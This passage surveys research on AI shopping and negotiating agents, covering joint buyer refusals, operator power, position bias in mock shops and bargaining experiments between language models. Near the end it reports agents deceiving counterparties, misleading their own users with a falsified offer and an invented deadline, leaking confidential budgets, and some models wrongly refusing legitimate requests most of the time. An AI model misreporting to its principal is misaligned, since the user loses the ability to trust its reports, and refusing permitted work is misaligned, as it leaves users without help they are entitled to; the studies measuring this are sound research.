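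How much each buyer values the product also determines who is likely to defect. A buyer who values it at $10.50 risks only 50 cents by refusing and should refuse if success is more than one-ninth likely. A buyer who values it at $20 risks $10 and should refuse only if success is more than 71 percent likely. The people who need the product most are therefore the hardest to keep in the group, even though they would save the same $4 as everyone else.

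A buyer who refuses to pay $10 for a product can buy it from a rival that charges $7, without coordinating with anyone. Coordination can still help if buyers prefer different sellers. Suppose two car rental companies each have costs of $250 per rental and quote each customer separately. One traveller values the first company's car $20 more than the second's, and another traveller has the opposite preference. Each company can charge $270 to the traveller who prefers its car, because the other company cannot profitably go below $250. If the two travellers commit to renting both cars from whichever company makes the better offer, neither company has an advantage with the pair, and the price falls to $250 per car. One traveller gets the less preferred car, but the pair saves $40 and loses only $20 in value.

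This is a simple case of Dana's (2012) argument in *Buyer groups as strategic commitments* that even small groups can increase competition. The result depends on the group's commitment to buy from only one seller. Jeon and Menicucci (2018), in *On the Unprofitability of Buyer Groups When Sellers Compete*, assume that buyers cannot make this commitment and that they operate in separate markets. A group then has no effect if the sellers' cost per additional unit does not rise with output, and it leaves the buyers worse off if it does.

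A single buying agent that controls all demand can push prices down without refusing to buy. In another of Calzolari's simulations, two selling agents that could learn to keep prices high faced one buying agent that could misstate its demand. The buying agent learned to exaggerate how much it would buy from whichever seller was cheaper. This made undercutting more tempting, so the sellers could not keep prices as high. Total welfare rose by 10.8 percent, and most of the gain went to the buyer. Because the sellers sold more, their profits did not fall.

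### Recruitment, defection and verification

To reach the threshold, a group has to recruit enough agents, keep them from defecting and let the seller verify that they will hold out. Messages, tacit learning, a shared model and a common operator solve different parts of this problem.

Messages help most with recruitment. Agents that can communicate could count pledges and make each one conditional on the other 66. Only experiments can show whether they do so in practice, and competition law may forbid some agreements of this kind. A pledge alone does not stop an agent from later accepting a private offer. Agents might solve this problem by reading each other's code before they act. *An Economy of AI Agents* describes theoretical work in which such agents cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player normally gains by defecting. A buying agent's program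 could refuse if at least 66 others run the same program and buy otherwise.

*Conditional Recall* (2025) lists reasons why this may fail, including code that others cannot fully inspect and code that someone changes after inspection. Agents built on language models are especially hard to inspect because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters and often on instructions that outsiders cannot see.

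Tacit learning seems much less suited to buyers than to sellers. Two selling agents can see each other's prices and respond within a few rounds. In the example, a buying agent that tries refusing loses $2 each time unless 66 others happen to refuse in the same round, and it would probably learn to stop long before that happened. It may also be unable to see what other buyers did, so it could not tell whether a failed refusal had come close to working.

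A shared model could lead 67 agents to refuse without anyone intending it, much as in the prepaid-fuel example. An agent that knew the others ran on the same model could expect them to answer as it does, which would reduce the worry about refusing alone. But the agents' principals give them different instructions, and one who urgently needs the product may tell her agent to pay whatever it costs. The seller can run the model to verify how it responds. The same tests might also reveal a product description that gets the model to accept $10, and all 67 agents could then accept that price.

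A common operator comes closest to solving all three problems. It can recruit users through a default setting, and no agent will defect on its own from a policy the operator controls. The seller can observe that policy across many transactions. The operator also has a reputation to protect. Schelling noted that a union negotiating with many employers can hold firm more credibly than an employer that deals with only one union, because a concession in one negotiation would weaken the union in the others.

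The operator's users can still undo the refusal. Under an advisory mandate they can ignore the advice, and under an executing mandate they can switch agents or buy the product themselves. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) studies what players can achieve through a common intermediary. In the weakest case, the intermediary cannot punish anyone who opts out, so it can sustain a plan only if each player would rather delegate the decision than make it alone. In the example, an operator with exactly 67 users passes this test, because a user who left would bring back the $10 price. With 90 users, any one user could leave without losing anything.

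The operator may also end the refusal for reasons unrelated to its users. In Schelling's bet, the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer. A rental company could likewise offer the operator a commission, and the users might never find out why their agents had started paying $10 again.

### A counterweight to sellers, or a new gatekeeper

Buyer power is easiest to defend where sellers already have market power. Gal and Elkin-Koren argue that buyer power could protect small consumers in particular, who have no other way to resist a powerful supplier. They suggest that agents could recognise a cartel and refuse to deal with it until prices fall. Agents could also turn down a very low price meant to drive out competitors, or regularly buy something from a new supplier. However, all of these policies have a free-rider problem, because a person whose agent rejects today's lowest price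 pays more now for competition that will benefit everyone later.

Lower prices can also leave suppliers with too little to invest. In the 100-buyer example, the seller earns $600 at $10 and $200 at $6. If it must spend $250 developing a new product before selling any, it will not do so when it expects a successful refusal. Gal and Elkin-Koren report this as one of the harms that competition authorities have considered. Inderst and Wey find, however, that larger buyers can increase a supplier's incentive to cut costs, partly because lower costs make the buyers' alternative sources of supply less valuable. That part of their argument relies on buyers that compete with one another, as supermarkets do, so it does not directly apply to households.

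In *Fueling Concentration*, Agranat and Gal (2025) are more worried about competition among operators. An operator with many users can win better terms, which attract more users and strengthen its position. Eventually it may beat rivals that have better technology. In their example, an agent represents 25 percent of the buyers at the retailer Target, and Target might yield to avoid losing those sales. Under the threshold formula, a 25 percent share could win a price cut of up to a quarter of the seller's margin if everyone pays the same price.

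They add that an operator can combine its power across products, for instance if it buys for 20 percent of flashlight buyers, 15 percent of tomato buyers and 10 percent of mug buyers. Suppose a shop has 100 buyers for each product and earns $6 per sale. By withholding only flashlight purchases, the operator could force a discount of at most $1.20 per flashlight. By threatening to withhold purchases of all three products, it could force a discount of $2.70 per flashlight. In this simple case, the shop gives up no more in total than it would in three separate disputes, but the operator can choose which products are discounted.

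Whether this makes the largest operator unbeatable depends on who gets the better terms. People have a strong reason to join and stay with the operator if only its users get the discount, but they gain nothing extra by joining if sellers must lower the price for everyone. An operator whose discount is exclusive may then try to protect its advantage. Gal and Elkin-Koren warn that it could require suppliers not to deal with rival agents or not to offer anyone else a lower price.

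Chatbot usage is already concentrated. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together accounted for around 85 percent of usage in 2025 and about 91 percent in 2026. But people who use a chatbot have not necessarily let it withhold their purchases. In the survey, 23 percent of American adults trusted AI with a transaction. An operator that served all of them would still be far below the two-thirds share in the example. With 23 of the 100 buyers, it could force the price down only from $10 to $8.62.

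An operator strong enough to win a large discount might keep much of it, like the shopbot that charged for price quotes. It could get the price down from $10 to $6 for its own users, charge them a $3 fee and still save them $1. Competing operators could force the fee down, but only if users can switch easily. Gal and Elkin-Koren expect switching to be costly when an agent has learned from years of a person's purchases and that history can't be moved to another agent.

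## Experiments on what buying agents choose and how alike their choices are

In the example with 100 buyers, 67 agents had to refuse the same price before the seller would cut it. Agents that run on the same model may make the same choice without planning to. Researchers can measure how often this happens by giving an agent the same shopping task many times. These experiments also test whether an agent buys whatever suits its principal best, as many of the economic models assume.

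### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. The agent opens the shop, searches for a product such as a stapler and receives a screenshot of eight listings in two rows of four. The researchers tell it that the customer has no particular requirements and ask it to pick something that would work well for a typical person. The agent explains its reasoning and puts one product in the cart. The listings are copied from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The main results are for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

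To measure market shares, the researchers ran 1,000 trials in each category, changing only the order of the products. To learn what drives the choices, they made 500 versions of each category's page and randomly varied every listing's position, price, rating and number of reviews. They also put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four listings, an "Overall Pick" badge on another and a low-stock notice on a listing with neither label. Because they assigned the badge at random, its effect can't be confused with the product's quality.

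They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It scores each listing by adding up contributions from its price, rating, position and other features. If listing *j* has score *U*ⱼ, the chance that the agent picks it is exp(*U*ⱼ) divided by the sum of exp(*U*) over all eight listings. A feature that adds *b* to the score therefore multiplies the odds by exp(*b*). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge adds 1.06, which multiplies the odds by 2.9. A product the agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time has odds of 1 to 9, and the badge improves them to 2.9 to 9, or a 24 percent chance. The badge raises the same 10 percent chance to 20 percent with GPT-4.1 and 43 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowers the 10 percent chance to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent, depending on the model.

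ACES isolates a single step of shopping. In slides about the study, Allouah and colleagues note that the agent doesn't scroll, open product pages, read reviews or know anything about the customer. They also left out models that reason at length before answering. A later poster by the same team, including Besbes and Kanoria, lists newer models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview) and reports the same broad patterns, including large differences between models.

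### Favourites, and products that never sell

Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, in 45 percent of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25 percent. If the eight watches had sold equally well, each would have had 12.5 percent. Some products, such as the Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers, never sold.

Given these shares, the chance that two customers both end up with the Fitbit Inspire depends heavily on which models they use. It is about 20 percent (0.45 × 0.45) if both use Claude Sonnet 4, about 6 percent if both use GPT-4.1, and about 11 percent if one uses Claude Sonnet 4 and the other uses GPT-4.1.

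The agents' favourite watch may really be the best value for a typical person, so Allouah and colleagues ran separate tests in which one listing was plainly better. When eight listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 missed it 29 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 missed it 15 percent of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always found it. When one listing was 1 percent cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed it 9 percent of the time and the other two almost never did. Agents sometimes gave odd reasons for passing over the cheaper listing, dismissing its price as a display error or preferring the "standard" price that the other seven shared.

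More recent models still share some favourites, at least when they give advice. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) asked seven model configurations for recommendations, with six versions of the question in each category. It reports that all seven had the same most frequent first choice in 28 of 161 categories. In one of these, tools for installing software packages, every configuration put pnpm first every time, although npm also appeared in all 42 answers. Agreement was weaker on life insurance, where the share of answers that put the leader first ranged from 33 to 100 percent across configurations. The models also tended to favour their own makers' products, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's. Since all seven agreed in only a minority of categories, a shop that lost one company's agents might keep another's.

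### The same product in a different place

Position bias is a tendency to choose a product because of where it appears. All three main ACES models favoured the top row, but different parts of it. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how often each model would pick each position if all eight products were identical.

| | Top row, column 1 | Top row, column 2 | Top row, column 3 | Top row, column 4 | Whole bottom row |
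|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% | 23% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 8% | 20% | 17% | 41% |

An unbiased agent would pick each position 12.5 percent of the time. The bias also affects how much sellers can charge. With Claude Sonnet 4, a seller that moved from the bottom row to the top could charge 113 percent more and keep the same chance of a sale, compared with only 17 percent more with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

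Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but it weakened Gemini's preference for the top row without removing it. When the agents received a plain text list instead of screenshots, Claude Sonnet 4 was still about 7.5 times as likely to pick an item at the top as an identical one at the bottom.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports a smaller effect when agents chose between two products. They picked the product shown first in 56 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when the seller's persuasive cues were weak. When the products had the same price and no cues, agents picked the first one almost every time. Averaging the choices by product hides this preference, because an agent that always picks the first product will pick each product half the time if each is shown first in half of the trials.

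Much of the position bias may depend on how much reasoning the agent does. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers in 7,000 sessions that separated inspecting a listing from choosing it. The agents inspected more listings than people did, and a low rank reduced their inspections less. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected their choices mostly when they used little reasoning effort, and greater effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one. The large ACES effects are therefore a poor guide to an agent that reasons at length, but an operator that limits reasoning to save computing power could bring them back.

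Position bias can make agents' choices either more or less alike. ACES shuffled the order of the products, so the bias spread purchases across them. If a real shop showed everyone the same order, the bias would concentrate purchases on one or two listings. Actual demand could therefore be more concentrated than the market shares measured in ACES.

### Whether people are more varied

ACES had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have spread their purchases more evenly. In the tasks where researchers have compared people with AI agents, people's choices varied more.

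*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) offered people and six LLMs a battery for $12.50 from a retailer that sells customers' data, or for $15 from one that does not. All six models chose the $15 retailer every time, and 70 percent of people chose it. At those rates, two people picked at random would choose differently about 42 percent of the time, while agents running on any of the six models would all choose the same retailer.

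In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), people and agents did the same shopping tasks with the help of an AI assistant. Duplicates made up 45 percent of the agents' selections and 23 percent of the people's. The agents' final choices were less diverse even though they had brought up a wider range of products than people usually consider. However, these agents were meant to imitate particular participants rather than shop on their behalf.

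*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* cites several other studies with similar findings and suggests that they arise because models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data, and the leading models learn from much the same text. But most of this evidence concerns agents that know little about their principals. A traveller who tells her agent that she hates small cars gives it a reason to choose differently from other people's agents, so better personalisation could restore some of the lost variety. ACES suggests that instructions can change how agents respond to price, though not to position. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to prioritise price, a 10 percent discount raised a product's odds of being chosen by 165 percent, compared with about 18 percent under the ordinary instructions.

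### A boycott that nobody organised

During the ACES study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the final Gemini 2.5 Flash. Allouah and colleagues repeated the trials with the same listings and found large changes in market share. The Fitbit Versa and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points, and the most often chosen brands of office lamp and toilet paper changed. The model's slight preference for the bottom row also became a preference for the top row.

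If 1,000 customers had used this agent to buy washing machines, Kenmore would have lost about 250 of them on the day of the update, although its price and product had not changed. The agents would not have been responding to one another or trying to win anything from Kenmore, but the company might reasonably have mistaken their correlated choices for a boycott. A price cut might not have brought the customers back.

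Agents that make the same choice without coordinating can put as much pressure on a seller as agents that refuse together, but they may respond differently when the seller tries to win customers back one at a time. Suppose every agent avoids the battery retailer that sells data. An agent that avoids it only because it values privacy at $3 would accept a battery at $11, since the $4 saving is worth more to it. An agent that has joined a refusal may turn down the same offer because accepting would weaken the group.

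Researchers could therefore use a private offer to tell the two apart. They could make an agent an offer that it accepts when alone, then repeat the offer when the agent belongs to a group that is refusing. They could also keep the offer the same and change only what the agent learns about others, such as by telling it that half of the group has given in. If the agents' choices are only correlated, news about what other agents did should make no difference unless it also contains information about the product. The agents in ACES had no contact with one another, so any similarity must have come from the model, the instructions or the page.

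Real markets rarely allow such clean tests, but sales records can help. Suppose 1,000 agents see the same page and each independently has a 10 percent chance of buying a certain product. About 100 will buy it, and 95 percent of the time the number will be between roughly 81 and 119. If sales jump between zero and several hundred while the page, the model version and the instructions stay the same, something probably links the agents' decisions. An investigator without a record of model updates could easily mistake an update for such a link.

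Swapping models can also help show why agents refuse. If some agents stop refusing when they move to a different model, the old model's preferences were probably the cause. A refusal that persists across several unrelated models is more likely to come from an agreement or a shared instruction, though the battery example shows that unrelated models can share a preference.

None of these tests works well when the agents share an operator, because they can all follow one policy without reacting to one another. Only the operator's instructions and internal records would show that the policy was meant to change a seller's terms. The policy could be a single sentence, such as an instruction to prioritise price. Under the ordinary ACES instructions, a product that makes up a tenth of GPT-4.1's purchases would lose about 13 percent of its sales if its price rose by 10 percent. With the instruction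 to prioritise price, it would lose about 56 percent. An operator that made this instruction the default would discourage sellers from raising prices without asking any agent to forgo a purchase.

### Mistakes that sellers can plan for

A popular model's mistake may be worth a seller's attention because the model repeats it for millions of customers. Allouah and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 act for a seller and rewrite one product's title in each category. It could mention only true features, and it had data on what the buying agents had bought. The new title made no significant difference in three-quarters of the cases, but in the rest the effect was sometimes large. One mousepad gained 22 percentage points of market share among GPT-4.1 buyers, but only 5 among Claude Sonnet 4 buyers and an insignificant 2 among Gemini buyers. A seller that wants to exploit such quirks therefore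 has to know which model its customers use.

Sellers can also choose how to present a price. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulates two sellers, each offering a subscription with a monthly charge, usage fees, credits and a setup charge. Each seller picks one of three markups and one of three descriptions. One description states the rules directly, another puts the clauses in a different order, and the third quotes annual and per-100-unit amounts that the buyer has to convert. The choice of description doesn't change the bill. A language model then buys one of the subscriptions or neither.

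In Ning's experiment, the buying agent chose the best option in 84 percent of decisions when it had a calculator, but in only 69 percent when it was given the correct total payment. The calculator also left consumers better off when every combination of markups and descriptions was equally common.

The ranking reversed once the sellers chose their most profitable strategies. Ning looked for equilibria, meaning patterns of markups and descriptions in which neither seller could gain by changing only its own strategy. There can be many equilibria, so Ning compared the worst one for consumers in each case. Consumer surplus was 53 units when the agent received the total and 33 when it had the calculator.

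An invented example shows how a more accurate agent can be worse for its principal. Suppose one agent picks the more expensive of two identical rental cars 10 percent of the time, however large the price difference. A company could charge $100 more than its rival and still get a tenth of the customers. Another agent is wrong 30 percent of the time, but all its mistakes happen when the prices are within a dollar of each other, so a company gains nothing by charging $100 more. The second agent makes three times as many mistakes but gives sellers far less reason to raise prices. Ning does not establish that this is why the ranking reversed, and the calculator's mistakes also cost less on average before the sellers adjusted.

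The reversal is uncertain. When Ning chose the sellers' strategies using 32 scenarios and tested them unchanged on another 16, showing the total had an advantage of 26 units, with a 95 percent interval from 11 to 42. But when Ning recalculated the equilibria on resampled scenarios, the advantage ranged from −13 to 34. The result mainly shows that a test on fixed offers can rank buying agents in the wrong order, and is weaker evidence for showing totals.

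### When a platform and its sellers learn separately

Platforms can exploit agents' biases too, because they decide which product appears where. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates one platform, six sellers of different quality and a buying agent. The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments instead of quality, which products get a badge, and whether to show a decoy that makes another product look better. Sellers choose how much to pay for prominence and how aggressively to tailor their descriptions to the agent. The platform and the sellers use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the early pricing simulations, and never communicate.

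Affonso ran 100 simulations of 20,000 rounds for each arrangement and measured consumer surplus as the quality of the purchase minus its price. In the baseline, the platform ranks by quality and nobody manipulates the agent.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

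Consumers lose 37.1 percent, more than twice the 17.4 percent (27.0 minus 9.6) they would lose if the two effects added up. When the platform ranks by quality, sellers with the best products earn the highest margins and can spend the most on their descriptions, so manipulation steers the agent towards good products. When sellers can buy the top positions, low-quality sellers get them too, and manipulation then helps sell worse products. The weakest seller's share of sales rises from 5.5 to 18.6 percent.

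Position bias causes most of the harm to consumers. By itself it produces a loss of 29.4 percent, and without it, manipulated descriptions leave consumers slightly better off. Affonso describes the platform's ranking rule as an on-off switch, because sellers' learning helped consumers at every payment weight tested up to 0.67 and badly hurt them at 1, where quality no longer affected the ranking. But the simulations included no weights between 0.67 and 1, so the change could be more gradual.

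Affonso calls the outcome "vertical tacit collusion". The platform and the sellers each profit from the same weakness in the agent. Unlike the competing sellers that tacitly collude in pricing experiments, they do not hold back from competing with one another or punish anyone who competes.

The buying agent in these simulations is a formula, not a live language model. It scores each product by adding up quality, price and a set of biases, then turns the scores into probabilities as the conditional logit does. Affonso set the size of the biases to match published measurements, including those from ACES. Using a formula allows millions of purchases to be simulated with little computation, but it also builds in the uniform, lasting bias that the sellers and the platform learn to exploit. "Manipulation" is a number from 0 to 3, so the agent reads no descriptions and cannot detect misleading ones.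 The agent's biases stay the same for all 20,000 rounds, whereas a single update to Gemini reversed that model's preference between rows. The formula also uses one set of biases to represent models that differ greatly. For example, a place in the top row helped a product far more with Claude Sonnet 4 than with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The simulation therefore shows what could happen if strong biases persist, and the effect disappears when Affonso removes them. If Wadi and Ma are right that greater reasoning effort removes much of the position bias, a well-configured agent could cause much less harm. The formula also makes the agent choose one of the six products every time, so it can't leave for another platform or buy nothing, the two responses that would cost the platform and its sellers money.

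## Experiments on bargaining between agents

The buying agents in the mock shops faced posted prices. In a bargaining experiment, an agent can also ask for a lower price or leave without a deal. A group of agents can hold out for better terms only if its members can refuse, so these experiments are also relevant to joint refusals.

### How researchers set up and score a negotiation

Suppose researchers turn the rental example into an experiment. They tell the buying agent that the traveller would pay up to $400, and they tell the selling agent that the car costs $250 to supply. Neither agent sees the other's number. The agents take turns sending messages and prices until one accepts, one walks away or they run out of rounds. At a price of *p*, the traveller's share of the surplus is (400 − *p*)/(400 − 250), so a deal at $310 gives her 60 percent.

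An agent can win a high average share of the surplus on the deals it closes by bargaining so hard that it loses many others. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a failed negotiation as zero whenever a deal was possible. An agent that wins 70 percent of the surplus in the deals it closes, but closes only 80 percent of possible deals, scores 0.56, less than one that closes them all and wins 60 percent. The benchmark also includes cases where no price suits both sides, such as when the buyer will pay at most $240 and the seller's cost is $250. A good agent walks away from these because any deal would lose money for one side.

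When an agent should walk away also depends on the buyer's alternatives. *PieArena* (2026) defines a party's outside option as the best it can do without the deal. If a rival company has offered the traveller a similar car for $330, that offer is her outside option. Her agent should then refuse to pay $360, even though the car is worth $400 to her and $360 is within her budget.

### Nine models and one hundred products

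In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 100 products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, with their real retail prices, and used GPT-4o to estimate wholesale costs. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the selling agent knew the cost. For each of 50 sampled products, the buying agent negotiated with five budgets, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below cost. The buying agent made the first offer, and talks could last up to 30 rounds. Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves.

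The choice of selling agent affected prices more than the choice of buying agent. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points across buying models, compared with 14.9 points across selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In a separate comparison that started with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average payment by 1 to 2 percent, while replacing the seller with a weaker model lowered it by 7 to 14 percent. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so these percentages probably mostly reflect house sales.

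Some agents also broke their instructions by buying above the budget or selling below cost. The table gives the rates for five of the nine models.

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

No buying agent exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price, but some agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Often, the selling agent had asked about the budget early on, the buying agent had revealed it despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller had raised its price to match.

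Agents with more money also bargained less. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap probably exists because an agent with a low budget can only close a deal at a large discount.

The individual scores are now mainly of historical interest. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues had 13 models each negotiate 1,800 times against a program with fixed rules. Twelve of them closed at least 95 percent of the possible deals and won between 52 and 69 percent of the surplus. GPT-4o-mini, included as an older reference, won 19 percent. A simple program that moved 30 percent closer to its limit with every offer won 39 percent. Current models reach deals at similar rates but still get different prices.

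Training a model to bargain can matter more than its general ability. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized Qwen model trained to bargain won 41 percent of the surplus as a buyer against a GPT-5.4 seller, while GPT-5.4 won 18 percent in the same role. The trained model never exceeded its budget.

### Value created, transferred and destroyed

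In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, a shop and a supplier agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each unit costs the supplier $30 and sells for $60 in the shop. Only the shop's agent is told whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. Liang and Xu compared 9,840 negotiations between language models with the equilibrium prediction of how two fully rational negotiators would behave.

The agents reached a deal in 98.9 percent of the main negotiations and achieved 95.4 percent of the best possible surplus, before any cost of delay. The companies' flagship models achieved 98.9 percent of that surplus, and their older baseline models achieved 91.0 percent. Most of the shortfall came from poorly chosen contract terms, such as the wrong quantity, and about a quarter came from failed talks.

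How patient the agents were prompted to be largely determined who got more of the surplus, but they split it more evenly than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, it got 40 percent of the surplus, compared with about 13 percent in equilibrium. When the seller was less patient, the buyer got 71 percent, compared with about 91 percent in equilibrium.

The division also varied by company. When models negotiated against copies of themselves, buyers won an average of 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's flagship kept only 27 percent when selling to its rivals' flagships. When two OpenAI models of different strength negotiated, the stronger one did better whether it was the buyer or the seller. Stronger agents also did better in Anthropic's Project Deal, a trial with real belongings.

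The agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. At the discount rates in the prompts, this delay destroyed 21 to 34 percent of the best possible surplus. A real principal might lose much less, because a round between two agents takes only seconds.

Liang and Xu also measured how often an agent accepted a contract that lost money for its principal. This happened in 19.2 percent of negotiations between baseline models, 0.6 percent between mid-tier models and none between flagships. Nearly all the bad contracts came from two models that do not reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B. In 79 percent of the cases, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

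Suppose average demand is 80 units and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A shop that orders 80 units will sell about 76 on average, because it has leftovers when demand is low and cannot sell more than 80 when demand is high. At $60 a unit, its expected revenue is about $4,560. An agent that assumes every unit will sell expects $4,800 and might agree to pay $4,700 for the order, an expected loss of about $140. The goods cost $2,400 to supply, so the contract still creates about $2,160 of expected value, but the supplier gains $2,300 at the shop's expense.

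### What a leaked reservation price costs

Suppose the rental company's agent can make the traveller one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The agent knows that the company's cost is $250, but it knows only that the traveller's reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere between $250 and $450. At a price of *p*, its expected profit is (*p* − 250) × (450 − *p*)/200. This is highest at $350, so the agent offers that price. The traveller accepts because the car is worth $400 to her. She gains $50 and the company gains $100.

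Now suppose her agent reveals that she would pay up to $400. The selling agent asks for $399, so she gains $1 and the company gains $149. The leak has moved $49 from her to the company without creating any value. But if her reservation price were $320, she would have refused the $350 offer, and the leak would have allowed a deal at $319, though the company would still have taken almost the entire gain.

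Agents sometimes reveal confidential price limits. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of a used-car seller whose agent reveals her $12,000 minimum, then accepts $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave. Li and Shi tested whether 13 models protected a principal's secrets while still carrying out her legitimate requests. On new test cases, one group of models leaked secrets 18 percent of the time and wrongly refused requests 9 percent of the time. Another group leaked secrets 1 percent of the time but wrongly refused requests 82 percent of the time. Special prompts and extra training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other.

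A shopper can reveal her reservation price without giving her agent a number. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an agent shop for headphones using customer profiles, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. They assigned each profile a reservation price between $50 and $500, which the agent never saw. Another agent read the conversation with the seller and estimated the reservation price. For every $100 increase in the assigned price, the estimate rose by $100. When the buying agent had a confidential dollar budget instead of a profile, the estimate rose by only $21.

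Removing references to the person's job and lifestyle from the conversations barely changed the result. The agent's questions still revealed how much the shopper might pay, for instance by dwelling on whether a $40 upgrade was worth it. But Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, and the assigned prices were the researchers' guesses about what such people would pay, so the estimates may partly reflect stereotypes that the model shares with the researchers. A real graduate student might happily spend $300. The experiment measured what a seller could learn, but not whether buyers ended up paying more.

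Agents don't always profit from knowing the other side's reservation price. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of a model submitted prices at the same time for up to six rounds. As soon as the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. Buyers won 58 to 70 percent of the surplus, depending on the model, when only the seller knew both reservation prices, and sellers won 62 to 68 percent when only the buyer knew both.

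Theory usually predicts the opposite. The uninformed agents opened with extreme offers, beyond the other side's true limit about two-thirds of the time, while the informed agents opened with more moderate offers and conceded more. Extreme offers were fairly safe in this design because the agents' information implied that a profitable deal always existed. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found a similar weakness in negotiations over several issues. Their agents could work out what the other side wanted, but opening offers affected the terms more than this knowledge did.

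Buyers can't rely on this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to maximise its profit as an informed seller. In one version, the average price rose above the untrained buyers' reservation price, so those buyers lost money on average.

The order of offers also affects how the agents divide the surplus. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) told each agent the other's reservation price and allowed one offer and one reply, as in the rental example. GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3 percent of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4 percent when they replied. With six messages, they took 74.5 percent when they went first and 32.6 percent when they went second. Leaking an agent's reservation price therefore seems most dangerous when that agent cannot make a counteroffer.

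Revealing exact values can also change the total gain when two agents trade several goods. In another experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, agents knew either which goods the other side preferred or exactly how much the other side valued each good. With exact values, total gains for GPT-6 Sol's agents fell from 98 to 91 percent of the maximum, as they made more counteroffers in which they gained less than the other side lost. Total gains for Claude Sonnet 5's agents rose from 72 to 86 percent because they found better trades.

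### When the user stays in the conversation

In most of these experiments, an agent receives instructions and then negotiates without further input from the user. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested what changes when a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, stays involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, including the sale of a used car and the division of $100. In some runs, the agent received the user's preferences in its prompt and decided alone. In others, it had to ask the user for them, could consult the user during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to the final deal.

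Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. The gain was 36 percent in a simple price negotiation, 1.4 percent in the car sale, and close to zero in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. It disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", and was 7.0 percent when the user gave real answers at the start and neutral ones afterwards. Much of the benefit therefore came from the user's advice, and a real person might give worse advice than GPT-5.6 Terra.

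The agents also misled the other side about twice as often, for example by inventing rival buyers to create urgency. In 14.3 percent of games, agents misled or improperly pressured their own user. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, and another invented a two-minute deadline. This conduct was not associated with higher earnings, and it continued when the user sent only neutral messages.

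Users in this study made the final decision, as under an advisory mandate, but could not see the conversation between the two agents. A traveller who relies on her agent's account of the offers may reject a good deal or approve a bad one.

### When agents walk away

The best current models usually refuse a deal that would lose them money. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models in cases where no price was within both sides' limits. The program on the other side never went past its own limit, so any agreement would have cost the tested agent money. Twelve of the models never reached an agreement, and the other did so in 0.17 percent of cases.

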